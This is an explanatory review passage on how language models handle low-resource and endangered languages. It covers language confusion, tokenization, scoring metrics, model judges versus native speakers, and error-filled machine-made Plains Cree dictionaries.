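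Knowing a closely related language also helps less with vocabulary than one might expect. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, tested 12 models on a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. The best model at defining dialect words got 6.3% right, and the best at supplying the word for a given definition got 1.5%. On the same two tasks with an English dictionary, the models averaged 87% and 59%. German can mislead a model because some dialect words resemble unrelated German ones. *Aaweiderworschd*, for example, has an ending that resembles *Wurst*, "sausage", but means a pickled cucumber. The test of supplying words required exact spelling, which is strict for a dialect whose name has two spellings, but this can't explain the poor definitions.

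### Switching to another language

A Kannada pronoun in a Tulu sentence is a small case of off-target output, meaning words or sentences in a language other than the one requested. Researchers who study larger languages mostly call this language confusion. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) distinguish replies entirely in the wrong language, replies with some lines in the wrong language, and replies with stray words in the wrong language. They tested 15 widely used languages, including Arabic and Vietnamese.

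When the user wrote in one language and expected an answer in it, GPT-4o replied entirely in that language 99% of the time. Llama 3 70B did so only 46% of the time, and 0% of the time in Korean, because it tended to answer in English. Its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 99%, so developers can largely fix the problem for languages they train on. Results were worse when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, with 92% for GPT-4o and 81% for Llama 3.1. These lower figures are the relevant ones for linguists who write their prompts in English.

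Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Confusion Gate* that language confusion had become rare in the leading models but had not disappeared. In translations into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Arabic and Thai, stray Latin letters appeared in 0.67% of replies from GPT-5's chat version, 0.5% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.35% from Claude Sonnet 4. The rate is probably higher for rare languages, since *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) reports that confusion is more common in languages with little training data. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) describes models abruptly switching languages even when the user has named the one to use.

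Zhang and colleagues also examined the points at which a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, could switch languages. A token from the wrong language was the most probable choice 57% of the time, but a token from the right language was among the top three in 99% of cases. So when the model favoured the wrong language, it nearly always had a suitable candidate but ranked it too low.

Part of the cause lies in how a model scores candidates. It stores a list of numbers, or vector, for every piece in its vocabulary and compares each vector with its current internal state h. The score for a piece with vector e is

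score = |h| × |e| × cos(h, e)

The cosine measures how closely h and e point in the same direction, and |h| and |e| are their lengths. A piece with a long vector can therefore outscore one whose vector is better aligned. In Qwen3-8B, the longest 5% of vectors include 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese pieces, 4.6% of pieces in Latin letters, and only 0.14% of pieces in other scripts. Zhang and colleagues note that vector length can't explain switches between English and Chinese, which both have long vectors, or between two languages with short ones.

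The method sorts pieces mainly by script, so it would miss *naanu* in a Tulu sentence written in Latin letters, or an Indonesian word in a Nasal sentence. Readers are also least likely to notice these substitutions. Even a piece from the right language may belong to the wrong word. The 99% figure comes from languages with plenty of text, so it is weak evidence of whether a model has any good candidate for a Tsez verb.

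### The translation barrier

A model that writes the wrong word may still have worked out the right idea. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models often solve a task internally in a well-known language and then fail to express the answer in the language requested. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. Normally only the last layer's result is converted into text, but a technique called the logit lens also converts the results of earlier layers.

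Bafna and colleagues had two models, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, translate 400 common words from each of Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. In the middle layers, the correct answer often appeared in a language other than the target, most often English. For major target languages such as French, the last few layers usually replaced it with the correct word in the target language. For Marathi, the correct answer tended to disappear without a correct Marathi word replacing it.

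To measure the effect, the researchers calculated what share of the failures had a correct answer at some earlier layer:

share due to translation = (correct at an earlier layer − correct at the end) / wrong at the end

If a model had 80 of 100 words right at an earlier layer and 30 right at the end, 50 of its 70 final errors, or 71%, would be words it had right earlier. This share was above half in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. For Spanish to Marathi with Llama 3.1, it was 91%. A larger version of Llama did better at the final step in the four pairs tested, but translation still accounted for much of the failure.

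The method probably overstates the barrier somewhat. It counts an intermediate answer as correct if any of several earlier layers contains a correct word in any of the studied languages except the source, but the final answer must be correct in one particular language. Single words are also an easy case, since it would be hard to say what counts as a correct intermediate answer for a whole sentence. Several of the target languages, such as Swahili and Thai, have far more text than most languages that linguists document.

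The hypothesis fits GPT-3's performance in Hawaiian, where the model could explain the word *mahina* but not produce it. It is most relevant to tasks where the model writes in the rare language, such as composing example sentences. When glossing or translating recordings, the model starts from the rare language and can fail before it has any answer to express. With Telugu as the source language, Aya-23 had the right answer at an earlier layer for only about 25% of words, compared with 85% for Spanish. A model is unlikely to do better with Tsez, a much smaller language.

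### Long words in small pieces

A model might have trouble with a Tsez verb if the pieces it receives don't match the verb's morphemes. Researchers have tested this idea on other languages. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of splitting words, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, so frequent words end up whole and rare ones in fragments. In Greenlandic (Kalaallisut), a single word can express what takes a whole clause in English, so a given word form may occur only once or never in the training text.

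In *Tokenization on Trial*, Ploeger, Saucedo and colleagues (2025) compared methods of splitting words into pieces, using about 40,000 pairs of Greenlandic and Danish legal phrases. Byte-pair encoding broke up two thirds of the Greenlandic words. They then checked the pieces against an analysis of 499 everyday words and phrases that a native speaker had corrected. The match score in the table combines the share of pieces that are real morphemes with the share of morphemes that the method found. Some mismatch is unavoidable because sounds change where Greenlandic morphemes meet, much as two vowels merge in the Tsez verb for "lick". The other columns give chrF, a translation score from 0 to 100 based on character sequences shared with a reference translation.

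| Splitting method | Match with morphemes | Danish to Greenlandic (chrF) | Greenlandic to Danish (chrF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.6 | 61.5 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 12% | 56.4 | 64.2 |
| Unigram | 34% | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Morfessor | 31% | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| FlatCat | 29% | 63.2 | 57.0 |

Byte-pair encoding had the worst splits of the four methods but came first for translation into Danish, which suggests that bad splits weren't the main cause of errors. Splitting clearly helped with translation into Greenlandic, but a closer match with morphemes didn't predict a better score there either, since Morfessor's splits matched morphemes nearly three times as well as byte-pair encoding's and its translations scored about the same. No speakers judged the translations, so the study can't show whether some methods lead to more plausible errors than others.

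Models predict text less well in languages like Turkish, which string many morphemes together, than in languages like English. Arnett and Bergen (2024) confirmed this gap in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, using 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. They found no evidence that splitting words in the wrong places causes the gap, and some evidence that splitting them less efficiently contributes to it. The gap shrank most when they equalised the amount of training data, adjusting for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. They conclude that no language is harder for a model because of how it builds words. Their smallest training sets had a million pieces of text, so the finding may not hold for a language with an hour of transcribed speech.

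The Tulu study seems to point the other way. Devadiga and Chopra found that replies tended to contain fewer Kannada words when the spelling needed fewer pieces per word. But the spellings also differed in script, and they report the same result for their best spelling as for their full prompt, so the instructions may have caused the reduction.

Splitting words into smaller pieces affects plausible errors because it removes almost all unknown words. Without splitting, 14% of the words in the Greenlandic test set were unknown to the system. With byte-pair encoding, almost none were, since the pieces can be combined to form any word. Koehn and Knowles show what can follow with the German verb *einkesselte*, "closed in on", which never occurred in their training text. The phrase-based system copied the verb unchanged into its English sentence. The neural system, which received the verb as *ein*,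 *kes*, *sel* and *te*, wrote that the police "stabbed" the man.

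## Measuring plausible errors, and what the scores miss

Anyone who knows German can tell that "stabbed" is a wrong translation of *einkesselte*, but researchers need automatic scores to compare systems over thousands of sentences. Most of these scores count the letters or words that differ between the output and a reference (a transcript, gloss or translation produced by a person), regardless of how much each difference matters.

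### Error rates and chrF

To calculate an error rate, a program finds the smallest number of changes that turn the output into the reference:

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the length of the reference. Counting in characters gives the character error rate, and counting in words or morphemes gives the word or morpheme error rate. All three can exceed 100% if the output is much longer than the reference. Terms vary between papers. *ParsTranslit* (2025), on converting between the Tajik and Persian scripts, uses "character error rate" for the number of changes before division and "normalized" for the figure after it.

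The translation score chrF compares character sequences of every length from one to six. For each length, precision is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. If P and R are the averages over the six lengths, then

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The usual setting is β = 2, according to *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page for Language Weaver's translation software. This gives recall more weight, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs.

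A Plains Cree verb shows how these scores can differ. Arppe (2024), in *AI – Artificial Idiocy not Intelligence*, found *nimîcisow* in what he considers a fraudulent, machine-made dictionary of this Indigenous Canadian language. The correct form is *nimîcison*, "I have a meal". Cree marks "I" on this verb with both the prefix *ni-* and the ending *-n*. The dictionary's form has the correct prefix, but its ending, *-w*, belongs to *mîcisow*, "he or she has a meal".

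One character in nine is wrong, which gives a character error rate of 11%. The word error rate is 100%, and if an analyst splits the word as *ni-mîciso-n*, the morpheme error rate is 33%. The two forms have the same length, so precision and recall are equal, and chrF is 100 times

(8/9 + 7/8 + 6/7 + 5/6 + 4/5 + 3/4) / 6 = 0.83

A score of 83 would be excellent for a translation, yet the person marking is wrong.

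Correct forms can do worse. Cree writers mark a long vowel with either a circumflex or a macron, and "daughter" in Rromani is *ćhaj* or *ćhej* depending on the dialect. If the reference contains only one variant, the other counts as an error:

| Reference | Output | Difference | Character error rate | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimîcison | nimîcisow | Wrong person | 11% | 83 |
| nimîcison | nimīcison | Valid spelling | 11% | 46 |
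| ćhaj | ćhej | Valid dialect form | 25% | 27 |

The macron lowers the chrF score so much because a change in the middle of a word breaks more character sequences than a change at the end. This effect mostly disappears in running text, where the sequences usually continue into the next word, but neither score distinguishes valid variants from mistakes even there. Researchers can standardise accents before scoring, but for dialect forms they need either several references or a speaker's judgement. Otherwise, a system that writes in the reference's dialect will score higher than an equally good system that writes in another.

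### Words that no dictionary lists

A simpler measure needs no reference translation:

share absent = words in the output that the dictionary lacks / all words in the output

For a language with many word forms, a program has to recognise stems and endings, because an ordinary dictionary leaves many forms out. A Cree dictionary may list *mîcisow* but not *nimîcison*. GiellaLT's *Plains Cree documentation* describes a program that analyses words this way, with about 16,500 stems, two thirds of them verbs, and rules for combining them with other morphemes. It should accept *nimîcison* and reject *nimîcisow*. Few rare languages have a tool like this.

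The measure is best at catching invented forms. A Rromani analyser would accept both words of *thuli bakro*, since each exists, and would miss the gender mismatch between them. It would also reject a correct word that its compilers had never recorded, and such gaps are common in a language that linguists are still documenting.

### What an average hides

Suppose two systems each transcribe 100 stretches of speech of equal length. The first gets 10% of the characters wrong in every stretch. The second transcribes 90 stretches perfectly. For the other ten, it produces fluent text unrelated to the recording, with an error rate of 100% on each. Both systems have an average character error rate of 10%.

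A transcriber can repair the first system's output while listening. The second system's output looks flawless, so its ten invented passages may end up in the corpus unless somebody plays those particular recordings. Researchers could distinguish the systems by also reporting the share of outputs with an error rate above, say, 50%.

For translations, a cut-off has to allow for chance overlap, because even useless output shares some letters with the reference. In *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT*, Ntohsi, Tuyishimire and colleagues (2026) had the translation model NLLB-200 translate Limbum, a Cameroonian language it wasn't trained on, into English. They concluded that the model had no usable knowledge of Limbum, but its translations still scored 12.5 on chrF++. In *Developing an English-Efik Corpus and Machine Translation System for Digitization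 Inclusion* (2026), the same model's "semantically weak" translations into and out of Efik, a Nigerian language, scored 11 and 15 on chrF. A score in the low teens may therefore mean that a system has translated almost nothing.

Partial credit also distorts comparisons between easy and hard tasks. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on translation tasks built from formal grammars, where each translation can be marked as an exact match or not. Both chrF++ and BLEU, an older score based on word sequences, made the models look better than the share of exact matches did. The gap often grew with longer sentences and larger grammars.

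### Back-translation and language identification

Most rare languages have few reference translations, so researchers look for checks that work without them. One is back-translation, which can't catch a mistake that a model makes consistently. GPT-3's Indonesian words passed this check. Bavarian *Kuchel* ("kitchen"), which a model wrote for "cake", would pass too if the same model also read *Kuchel* as "cake".

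Errors in the return translation can also make a good translation look bad. A second model helps only if its errors differ from the first model's, which is doubtful if both learned the language from the same few websites.

Grammar mistakes tend to disappear when a text is translated back into English. A model that translates *thuli bakro* as "fat ewe" has corrected the gender error. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compares grading methods, and this problem affects one of them, in which a model translates a text into English and then grades the English. The grade can show whether the content survived, but not whether the original was grammatical.

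Automatic language identification is meant to catch output in the wrong language. The simplest version counts how many characters belong to the expected script. In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, a study of Burmese and Armenian, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) accepted an answer as Burmese if more than 80% of its characters were Burmese, counted it as mixed between 50% and 80%, and counted it as a failure below that. They chose these thresholds by looking at their own data. The method would catch a reply in English, but it can't distinguish Tulu from Kannada when both are written in Latin letters.

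Better language identifiers learn typical letter sequences and words from samples of each language. Without samples of the rare language, they can only assign a sentence to one of the languages they were trained on. A correct label also doesn't show that the text is good, since an incorrect form like *nimîcisow* looks thoroughly Cree.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, often from 1 to 5 according to written instructions. Judges are cheap and always available, so they are tempting to use where speakers are scarce. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used them. Eight never checked the judge against people or reference labels, and three of those used it to grade text in low-resource languages. Other papers checked their judge only in English. None of the 33 covered an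 Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific Islands.

The review also cites a test in which judges graded parallel texts in 25 languages. Their agreement averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and was lowest in low-resource languages. Another study, of GPT-4 in nine languages, found a bias towards high scores where human raters disagreed. The bias was strongest in languages with less training data or a non-Latin script.

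Mehrabi and her co-authors had four freely available models grade texts in 27 languages, using nine kinds of instructions. Most of the texts were human-written references, so a low grade would usually be the judge's mistake. With the plainest instructions, Gemma 3 gave the reference answers to questions an average of 2.3 out of 5. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma's average by 0.83 points but lowered that of another judge, Aya Expanse, by 0.32. For translations, the judges' rankings of the instructions had a correlation of 0.46 in well-resourced languages but only 0.04 in low-resource ones. A prompt that works well with one judge therefore may not work well with another. Even with the best instructions, the judges' grades had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings.

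Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tested LLM judges on customer-support dialogues that they had generated with identical settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. According to Mehrabi and colleagues, scores for grammar and fluency were stable across the three languages, but scores for coherence weren't. Stable grammar scores can still be wrong, and these are national languages with far more text than most languages that linguists document.

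Finding individual errors is harder than giving an overall grade. Slides by Pirinen (2025) give figures for the North Sámi grammar test described earlier, in which ChatGPT checked 100 sentences. Only 17% of the errors it reported were real, and it found 13% of the errors that were there. For GramDivvun, a checker built from hand-written rules, the figures were 58% and 60%. The ChatGPT version is now old, but at the time a good rule-based checker was clearly the better choice for languages that had one.

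### The Bashkir study

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compares model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The researchers trained six models on Bashkir text and had them write short passages. Three native speakers rated 100 of these from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of the language. Three judge models of seven to eight billion parameters, trained mostly on Russian and English, rated the passages on the same scales.

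The researchers measured agreement between judges and speakers with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and 0.16 for correctness of the language. The last result wasn't statistically significant. With 100 passages, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.35, so the judges may have had a little skill at assessing correctness, but not much.

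The average scores for correctness of the language show what this meant for comparing models:

| Model that wrote the passages | Judges' average | Speakers' average |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.16 | 1.70 |

The judges ranked GPT-2 base first, while the speakers ranked it second from last. The judges also gave scores near the middle of the scale, so a developer relying on them would see little difference between the speakers' favourite and models that wrote poor Bashkir. Asking the judges to choose between two passages didn't help much, since nearly half of the comparisons ended in a tie.

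Automatic language identification would have missed much of this too. It classified about 60% of the word pieces written by each of the three larger models as Bashkir, but the speakers' scores for these models ranged from 3.0 to 3.8.

The judges were small models, and a leading commercial model might do better. But the six writers differed greatly in quality, which made it easier to rank their passages in roughly the right order. Judges would probably agree less with speakers if all the passages came from one model, as when a linguist checks a single system's output. Bashkir also has a corpus of about 47 million word pieces. For a language with as little text as Irabu, there is even less reason to trust an untested judge.

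### Confidence and internal states

A model's own probabilities are another possible warning sign, most useful when the model has learned the language well enough to give wrong words a low probability. Confidence in a translation into English partly measures how ordinary the English is. In the invented Tsez example earlier, the model with little training was far more confident in "Who ate the cake" than in the correct translation.

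Perplexity is a related measure of how well a model predicts genuine text, and lower is better. In the Bashkir study, GPT-2 medium had the lowest perplexity of the six models, 2.33, but speakers rated it lowest. This is partly because the GPT-2 models split a Bashkir word into almost eight pieces on average, about twice as many as YandexGPT, and small pieces are easier to predict. But the three GPT-2 models all split words the same way, and speakers still gave lower ratings to the ones with lower perplexity. Only 27% of the pieces that GPT-2 medium wrote were Bashkir, about half the share of the other two GPT-2 models. It could continue genuine Bashkir text fairly well but tended to switch languages when writing on its own.

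Researchers also look for warning signs in the numbers that the model's layers compute. The measure described earlier, of how much a translation depends on its source, could in principle flag output that is detached from the source, but not a translation that follows the source closely and misreads it. Other methods train a detector on examples of good and bad output, which speakers of the rare language would first have to label.

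Sinha and colleagues tried six detection methods on their graded answers about scientific papers, and most setups performed close to chance or below it. The methods were supposed to find answers that were fluent but false, a definition that would exclude a true answer with a wrong verb ending.

### What tests of factual answers measure

Most multilingual datasets on hallucination concern facts. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) built one of the broadest, MultiWikiQHalluA, from Wikipedia passages with questions and answers. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to include mostly subtle false facts, dates or numbers, and mark the altered parts. They then trained detectors to find such errors in other models' answers. The dataset covers 215 languages, but they trained detectors for only 30, all European, and reported results for four.

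The table gives the share of answers in which the detector flagged at least one word piece, for the smallest and largest of the five models tested.

| Language | Qwen3-0.6B | Cogito-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 3% |
| German | 17% | 6% |
| Danish | 52% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 19% |

The gap between the two models is much narrower when pieces are counted instead of answers. In Danish, the detector flagged 17% of the small model's pieces and 7% of the large model's, compared with 52% and 8% of their answers. The Danish detector classified about 90% of pieces correctly in tests, so some of the flagged answers are probably false alarms. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may be more common in languages with less training data. They add that models split words in such languages into more pieces, which gives the detector more chances to flag something.

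The dataset tests whether an answer agrees with the passage. It counts a wrong year as an error, even in faultless Icelandic, but not a wrong case ending. Poor results may indicate that a model struggles to understand a language, which is useful to know before asking it for translations, but good results don't show that it can write the language. GPT-5-mini may also have introduced grammatical mistakes into the training examples, and nothing in the procedure would have marked them.

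Factual scores can mislead even about facts. Trivedi and colleagues asked models 99 questions in Burmese about mpox, a viral disease, and used a separate program to sort the answers into three groups: those that followed from the correct answer, those that contradicted it, and neutral ones. Their hallucination rate was

H = contradictions / (contradictions + neutral answers + answers that follow)

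A vague answer usually counts as neutral, so it lowers the rate. SeaLLM, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, had one of the lowest rates, about 5%, but 40–50% of its answers were very generic. The sorting program was also unreliable. In a test with 50 Armenian questions, it marked nine of Llama's answers as contradictions, though human checkers had accepted them as true.

### Ratings by native speakers

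Every automatic check depends on some knowledge of the language, so the final test is a speaker's judgement. Raters should score fluency and accuracy separately. It helps to mix in human-written sentences and hide who or what wrote each one. If raters also mark down the human sentences, the cause may be a difference in dialect or spelling.

Several people should rate the same items, so that researchers can tell whether the scores depend on who gave them. The Bashkir study measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

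α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no better than chance. A common rule of thumb treats 0.667 as acceptable and 0.8 as high. The Bashkir raters reached 0.77 for both grammar and correctness of the language, and 0.69 for coherence. A score of 0.77 means they disagreed about 23% as much as they would have by chance. The wide range in quality probably helped, because raters agree more easily on large differences between passages than on small ones.

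Agreement can be low even when raters are careful, because they may speak different dialects. A speaker who says *ćhaj* may mark *ćhej* as a mistake, and a speaker of the other dialect may do the opposite. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* advises researchers to record who the raters are and how well they know the language, since raters may not know the dialect of a text.

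A small language may not have enough raters for any of this. Even for languages as large as Gujarati and Telugu, Sinha and colleagues had only one rater per language, who scored every answer once, so nobody can calculate agreement. If only a handful of people still speak a language fluently, the same person may have recorded the stories, checked the transcripts and helped to write the dictionary. That speaker's judgement is valuable, but it isn't an independent check on references they helped to produce.

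The number of items matters as well as the number of raters. Arabov and Khaybullina had only 9 to 11 passages from each of the larger models and recommend at least 30. Even 30 items leave a lot of uncertainty about rare mistakes. If a speaker checks 30 randomly chosen glosses and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 3%, the speaker would have to check about 100 glosses without finding an error, which would leave less time for new recordings.

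## Invented words, sentences and dictionaries

People use dictionaries to look up words they don't know, so they are unlikely to notice when an entry is wrong. The faulty verb *nimîcisow*, discussed earlier, comes from a series of books on Amazon that list the most frequent words of Plains Cree and other languages. Arppe reviewed some of the Cree entries in 2024, hoping to get the books withdrawn. He was looking for faults, but he gives a correction for nearly every entry he rejects, so other Cree linguists can check his judgements.

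### Eight common verbs

The list of verbs begins as follows.

| Entry | Meaning in the book | Arppe's correction |
|---|---|---|
| *aya* | have | Largely right, but Cree needs different stems for different kinds of object |
| *miyo* | do | "Good" or "well", and only as an element placed before a verb |
| *itêw* | be | "He or she speaks to someone" |
| *kiteyimiht* | know | Perhaps a distortion of *kiskêyihtam*, "he or she knows it" |
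| *mîcisow* | get | "He or she has a meal" |
| *nitawi* | go | Right meaning, but not a verb stem |
| *pimpahtâ* | come | "Run" |
| *niteh* | want | "My heart" |

Arppe counts five of the eight as entirely wrong, two as close and one as largely right. Three of the first seven nouns are also entirely wrong. (He notes that only the adjectives volume had sample pages, so it isn't clear which volume the verbs and nouns come from.)

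All eight meanings are among the most common verbs in English, which suggests that whoever made the list started from English and filled in the Cree. The adjectives volume also suggests an English starting point. Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree teacher from the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, explains in APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* that adjectives don't fully exist in Cree, where a single verb can express a whole sentence.

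### Kinds of error

The mistakes that Arppe and Lewis found fall into five kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real word, wrong meaning | *amisk*, "time" | It means "beaver" |
| Distorted word | *kiteyimiht*, "know" | It resembles *kiskêyihtam* |
| Invented word | *kostaw* | Lewis didn't recognise it |
| English sentence structure | *Niya aya nâpêw*, "I have a man" | Cree marks "I" on the verb, as in *nitayâwâw*, instead of using a separate pronoun |
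| Wrong inflection | *nimîcisow*, "I get" | The prefix means "I" but the ending means "he or she" |

Distorted and invented words can be hard to tell apart. *Kostaw*, for example, could be invented or a garbled form of a real word. Whether a check can catch the error matters more than which kind it is. A dictionary lookup would reject *kiteyimiht* but accept *amisk*, which is a real word.

Several kinds of error can occur in one sentence. The book translates *Nimîcisow niso maskihkiy* as "I get two medicines", but the verb refers to eating, not getting. The verb's ending is also wrong, and the noun lacks the plural ending *-a*. Arppe suggests that a linguist with a superficial knowledge of Cree might have written *nimîcin niso maskihkiya*, "I eat two medicines", which would be grammatical but unidiomatic.

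### The same request to ChatGPT

Arppe then asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o mini, for the ten most common Cree verbs with definitions and example sentences. The answer looked much like the books. For instance, it gave *Mīcisow mīcisa* for "I eat food", which uses the "he or she" form of the verb instead of the "I" form.

The answers also contradict each other. The first answer defines *nīhithaw* as "to sleep", but in its example sentences the word seems to mean "you", "slowly" and "outside". When Arppe asked for adjectives, the meaning of *nīhithaw* changed to "happy" and that of *mīcisow* to "good". The word *pākwāhk* meant "to run" in one list of verbs and "to play" in the next. A person who knows no Cree could spot these contradictions by asking twice, but the buyer of a printed list can't, because it gives only one meaning for each word.

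Arppe asked ChatGPT for a thousand nouns, and it offered a selection of ten. He feared that someone with fuller access to the model could get all thousand, for any language and any part of speech.

### Who made the books

Neither Arppe nor the journalists who covered the books could establish how they were made. Arppe first suspected that someone had combined entries and example sentences from his laboratory's own Cree dictionary and corpus, but he found no sign of direct copying. His evidence for a chatbot is that the books resemble ChatGPT's answers. APTN News ran the introduction of the adjectives book through three AI detectors, which all rated it 100% AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and a result for the introduction doesn't show where the Cree came from. APTN also found no trace of the supposed author, Thomas Bear, and no registration for the book's ISBN. Both findings suggest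 a fraudulent seller but don't show whether the seller used a language model.

Similar books covered other languages. In *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, Becking reports that Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, the Anishinabek Nation's language coordinator, bought a book of Ojibwe verbs credited to "Noah Whitecloud". She thought it was nicely set out, but then saw that it was full of wrong translations. Becking attributes the book to AI without giving proof, and mentions similar books on Inuktitut and Yurok. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* describes books on Abenaki with wrong translations and words that weren't Abenaki at all. Arppe also lists books on Kannada, Sanskrit and Norn, a Norse language of Orkney and Shetland that no longer has speakers who could check the book.

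Amazon removed the Plains Cree adjectives book and several others after APTN asked about them. A handful of similar books stayed on sale, and the Ojibwe series disappeared and then returned under new listings. The wider trade in AI-generated books has continued. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study that found thousands of self-published Amazon books with at least half their text generated by AI.

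### A controlled test in six languages

The Cree books show what can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether newer models do better. The best recent evidence comes from *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini write 54,000 sentences and short paragraphs in six Southeast Asian languages. The least-documented was Hitu, from Indonesia's Maluku Islands, for which they had a dictionary of 1,347 words.

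The simplest prompt gave only the language and a topic. Another added examples written by a native speaker. The fullest also included 300 dictionary entries with their meanings, mostly related to a single topic, with an instruction to use those that fitted. Since nobody has counted how often Hitu words occur, the researchers estimated each word's frequency from how often its English equivalent appears in Google Books.

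They then calculated the share of each text's words that were not in the dictionary. Two native speakers per language also rated a sample of the texts for fluency, from 1 to 5. In the table, "help" means both examples and dictionary words, and the ratings are for five-word sentences.

| Language | Dictionary size | Words absent, no help | Words absent, with help | Rating, no help | Rating, with help |
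|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 71,017 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 4.99 | 4.97 |
| Vietnamese | 33,968 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 4.67 | 4.54 |
| Javanese | 65,568 | 25% | 9% | 3.96 | 3.74 |
| Minangkabau | 33,149 | 37% | 6% | 3.50 | 4.32 |
| Acehnese | 10,638 | 41% | 6% | 3.07 | 4.34 |
| Hitu | 1,347 | 84% | 6% | 1.79 | 3.39 |

Examples alone lowered the share of absent words in Hitu only to 61%. Adding dictionary words lowered it to 6%, but speakers still rated five-word Hitu sentences 3.4, fifteen-word sentences 2.9 and paragraphs 2.8. A 3 means the text has a clear meaning but some grammatical errors or awkward phrasing, and a 2 means it has frequent errors. Someone who used these sentences in a grammar would therefore record errors along with correct Hitu.

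The raters also saw only the finished text, so they judged its fluency and not its accuracy. A fluent sentence about a beaver would get the top score even if the model had translated *amisk* ("beaver") as "time".

Letting the models reason before answering made little difference. Across Hitu, Minangkabau and Acehnese, it lowered the share of absent words from 29% to 23% for Gemini and from 35% to 32% for GPT. For Claude, the share rose slightly.

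### Refusals among the failures

The 84% includes refusals as well as invented Hitu. In the published samples of its unaided answers, Claude refused, stating in English that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. Speakers had instructions to give the lowest score to error messages and to text in another language, so an honest refusal counted the same as unintelligible Hitu. Claude's unaided texts averaged exactly 1.0 at every length, so it probably declined almost every time.

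Excluding Claude lowers the share of absent words only to about 81%, so the other two models clearly failed too. But it also raises the unaided rating for five-word sentences from 1.8 to 2.2, so the gain from examples and dictionary words is somewhat smaller than it appears.

When its prompt included the dictionary words, Claude wrote in Hitu instead of refusing. One five-word sentence, *Malole ma laka tarus nela*, scored 5, and a paragraph scored 3. The refusal was a clear warning, whereas someone has to check the Hitu text word by word. The text is an improvement for a linguist who can have a speaker check it, but the refusal was safer for a learner working alone.

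A similar shift occurs in translation. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026) sorts the errors in 68 translations for each of four languages, among them Erzya and Udmurt. Without help, between 39 and 54 of the 68 were unrelated to the source. Supplying dictionary entries and grammatical analyses cut this to between 10 and 24 in three of the languages, but barely changed it in Udmurt, whose dictionary did not include English. In the other three, smaller mistakes that are harder to notice became more common, such as choosing the wrong meaning of a word or misreading a person ending.

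A refusal is also weak evidence of what a model can do. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), GPT-5.4 left Balinese off its list of supported languages but translated a Balinese sentence into English. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with Akan, a language of Ghana. Claude Haiku's refusals in Hitu seem more justified, since its attempts with examples alone received ratings of only about 2.

### What the dictionary count measures

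Supplying dictionary words in the prompt is almost certain to lower the share of absent words, because the count checks each word against the same dictionary that the 300 supplied entries came from. For Hitu, those entries make up more than a fifth of the dictionary. A program that picked words from the list at random would score 0%, although its output would be nonsense. The fall from 84% to 6% therefore shows that the models followed the instructions, while the evidence that the text improved comes from the speakers' ratings.

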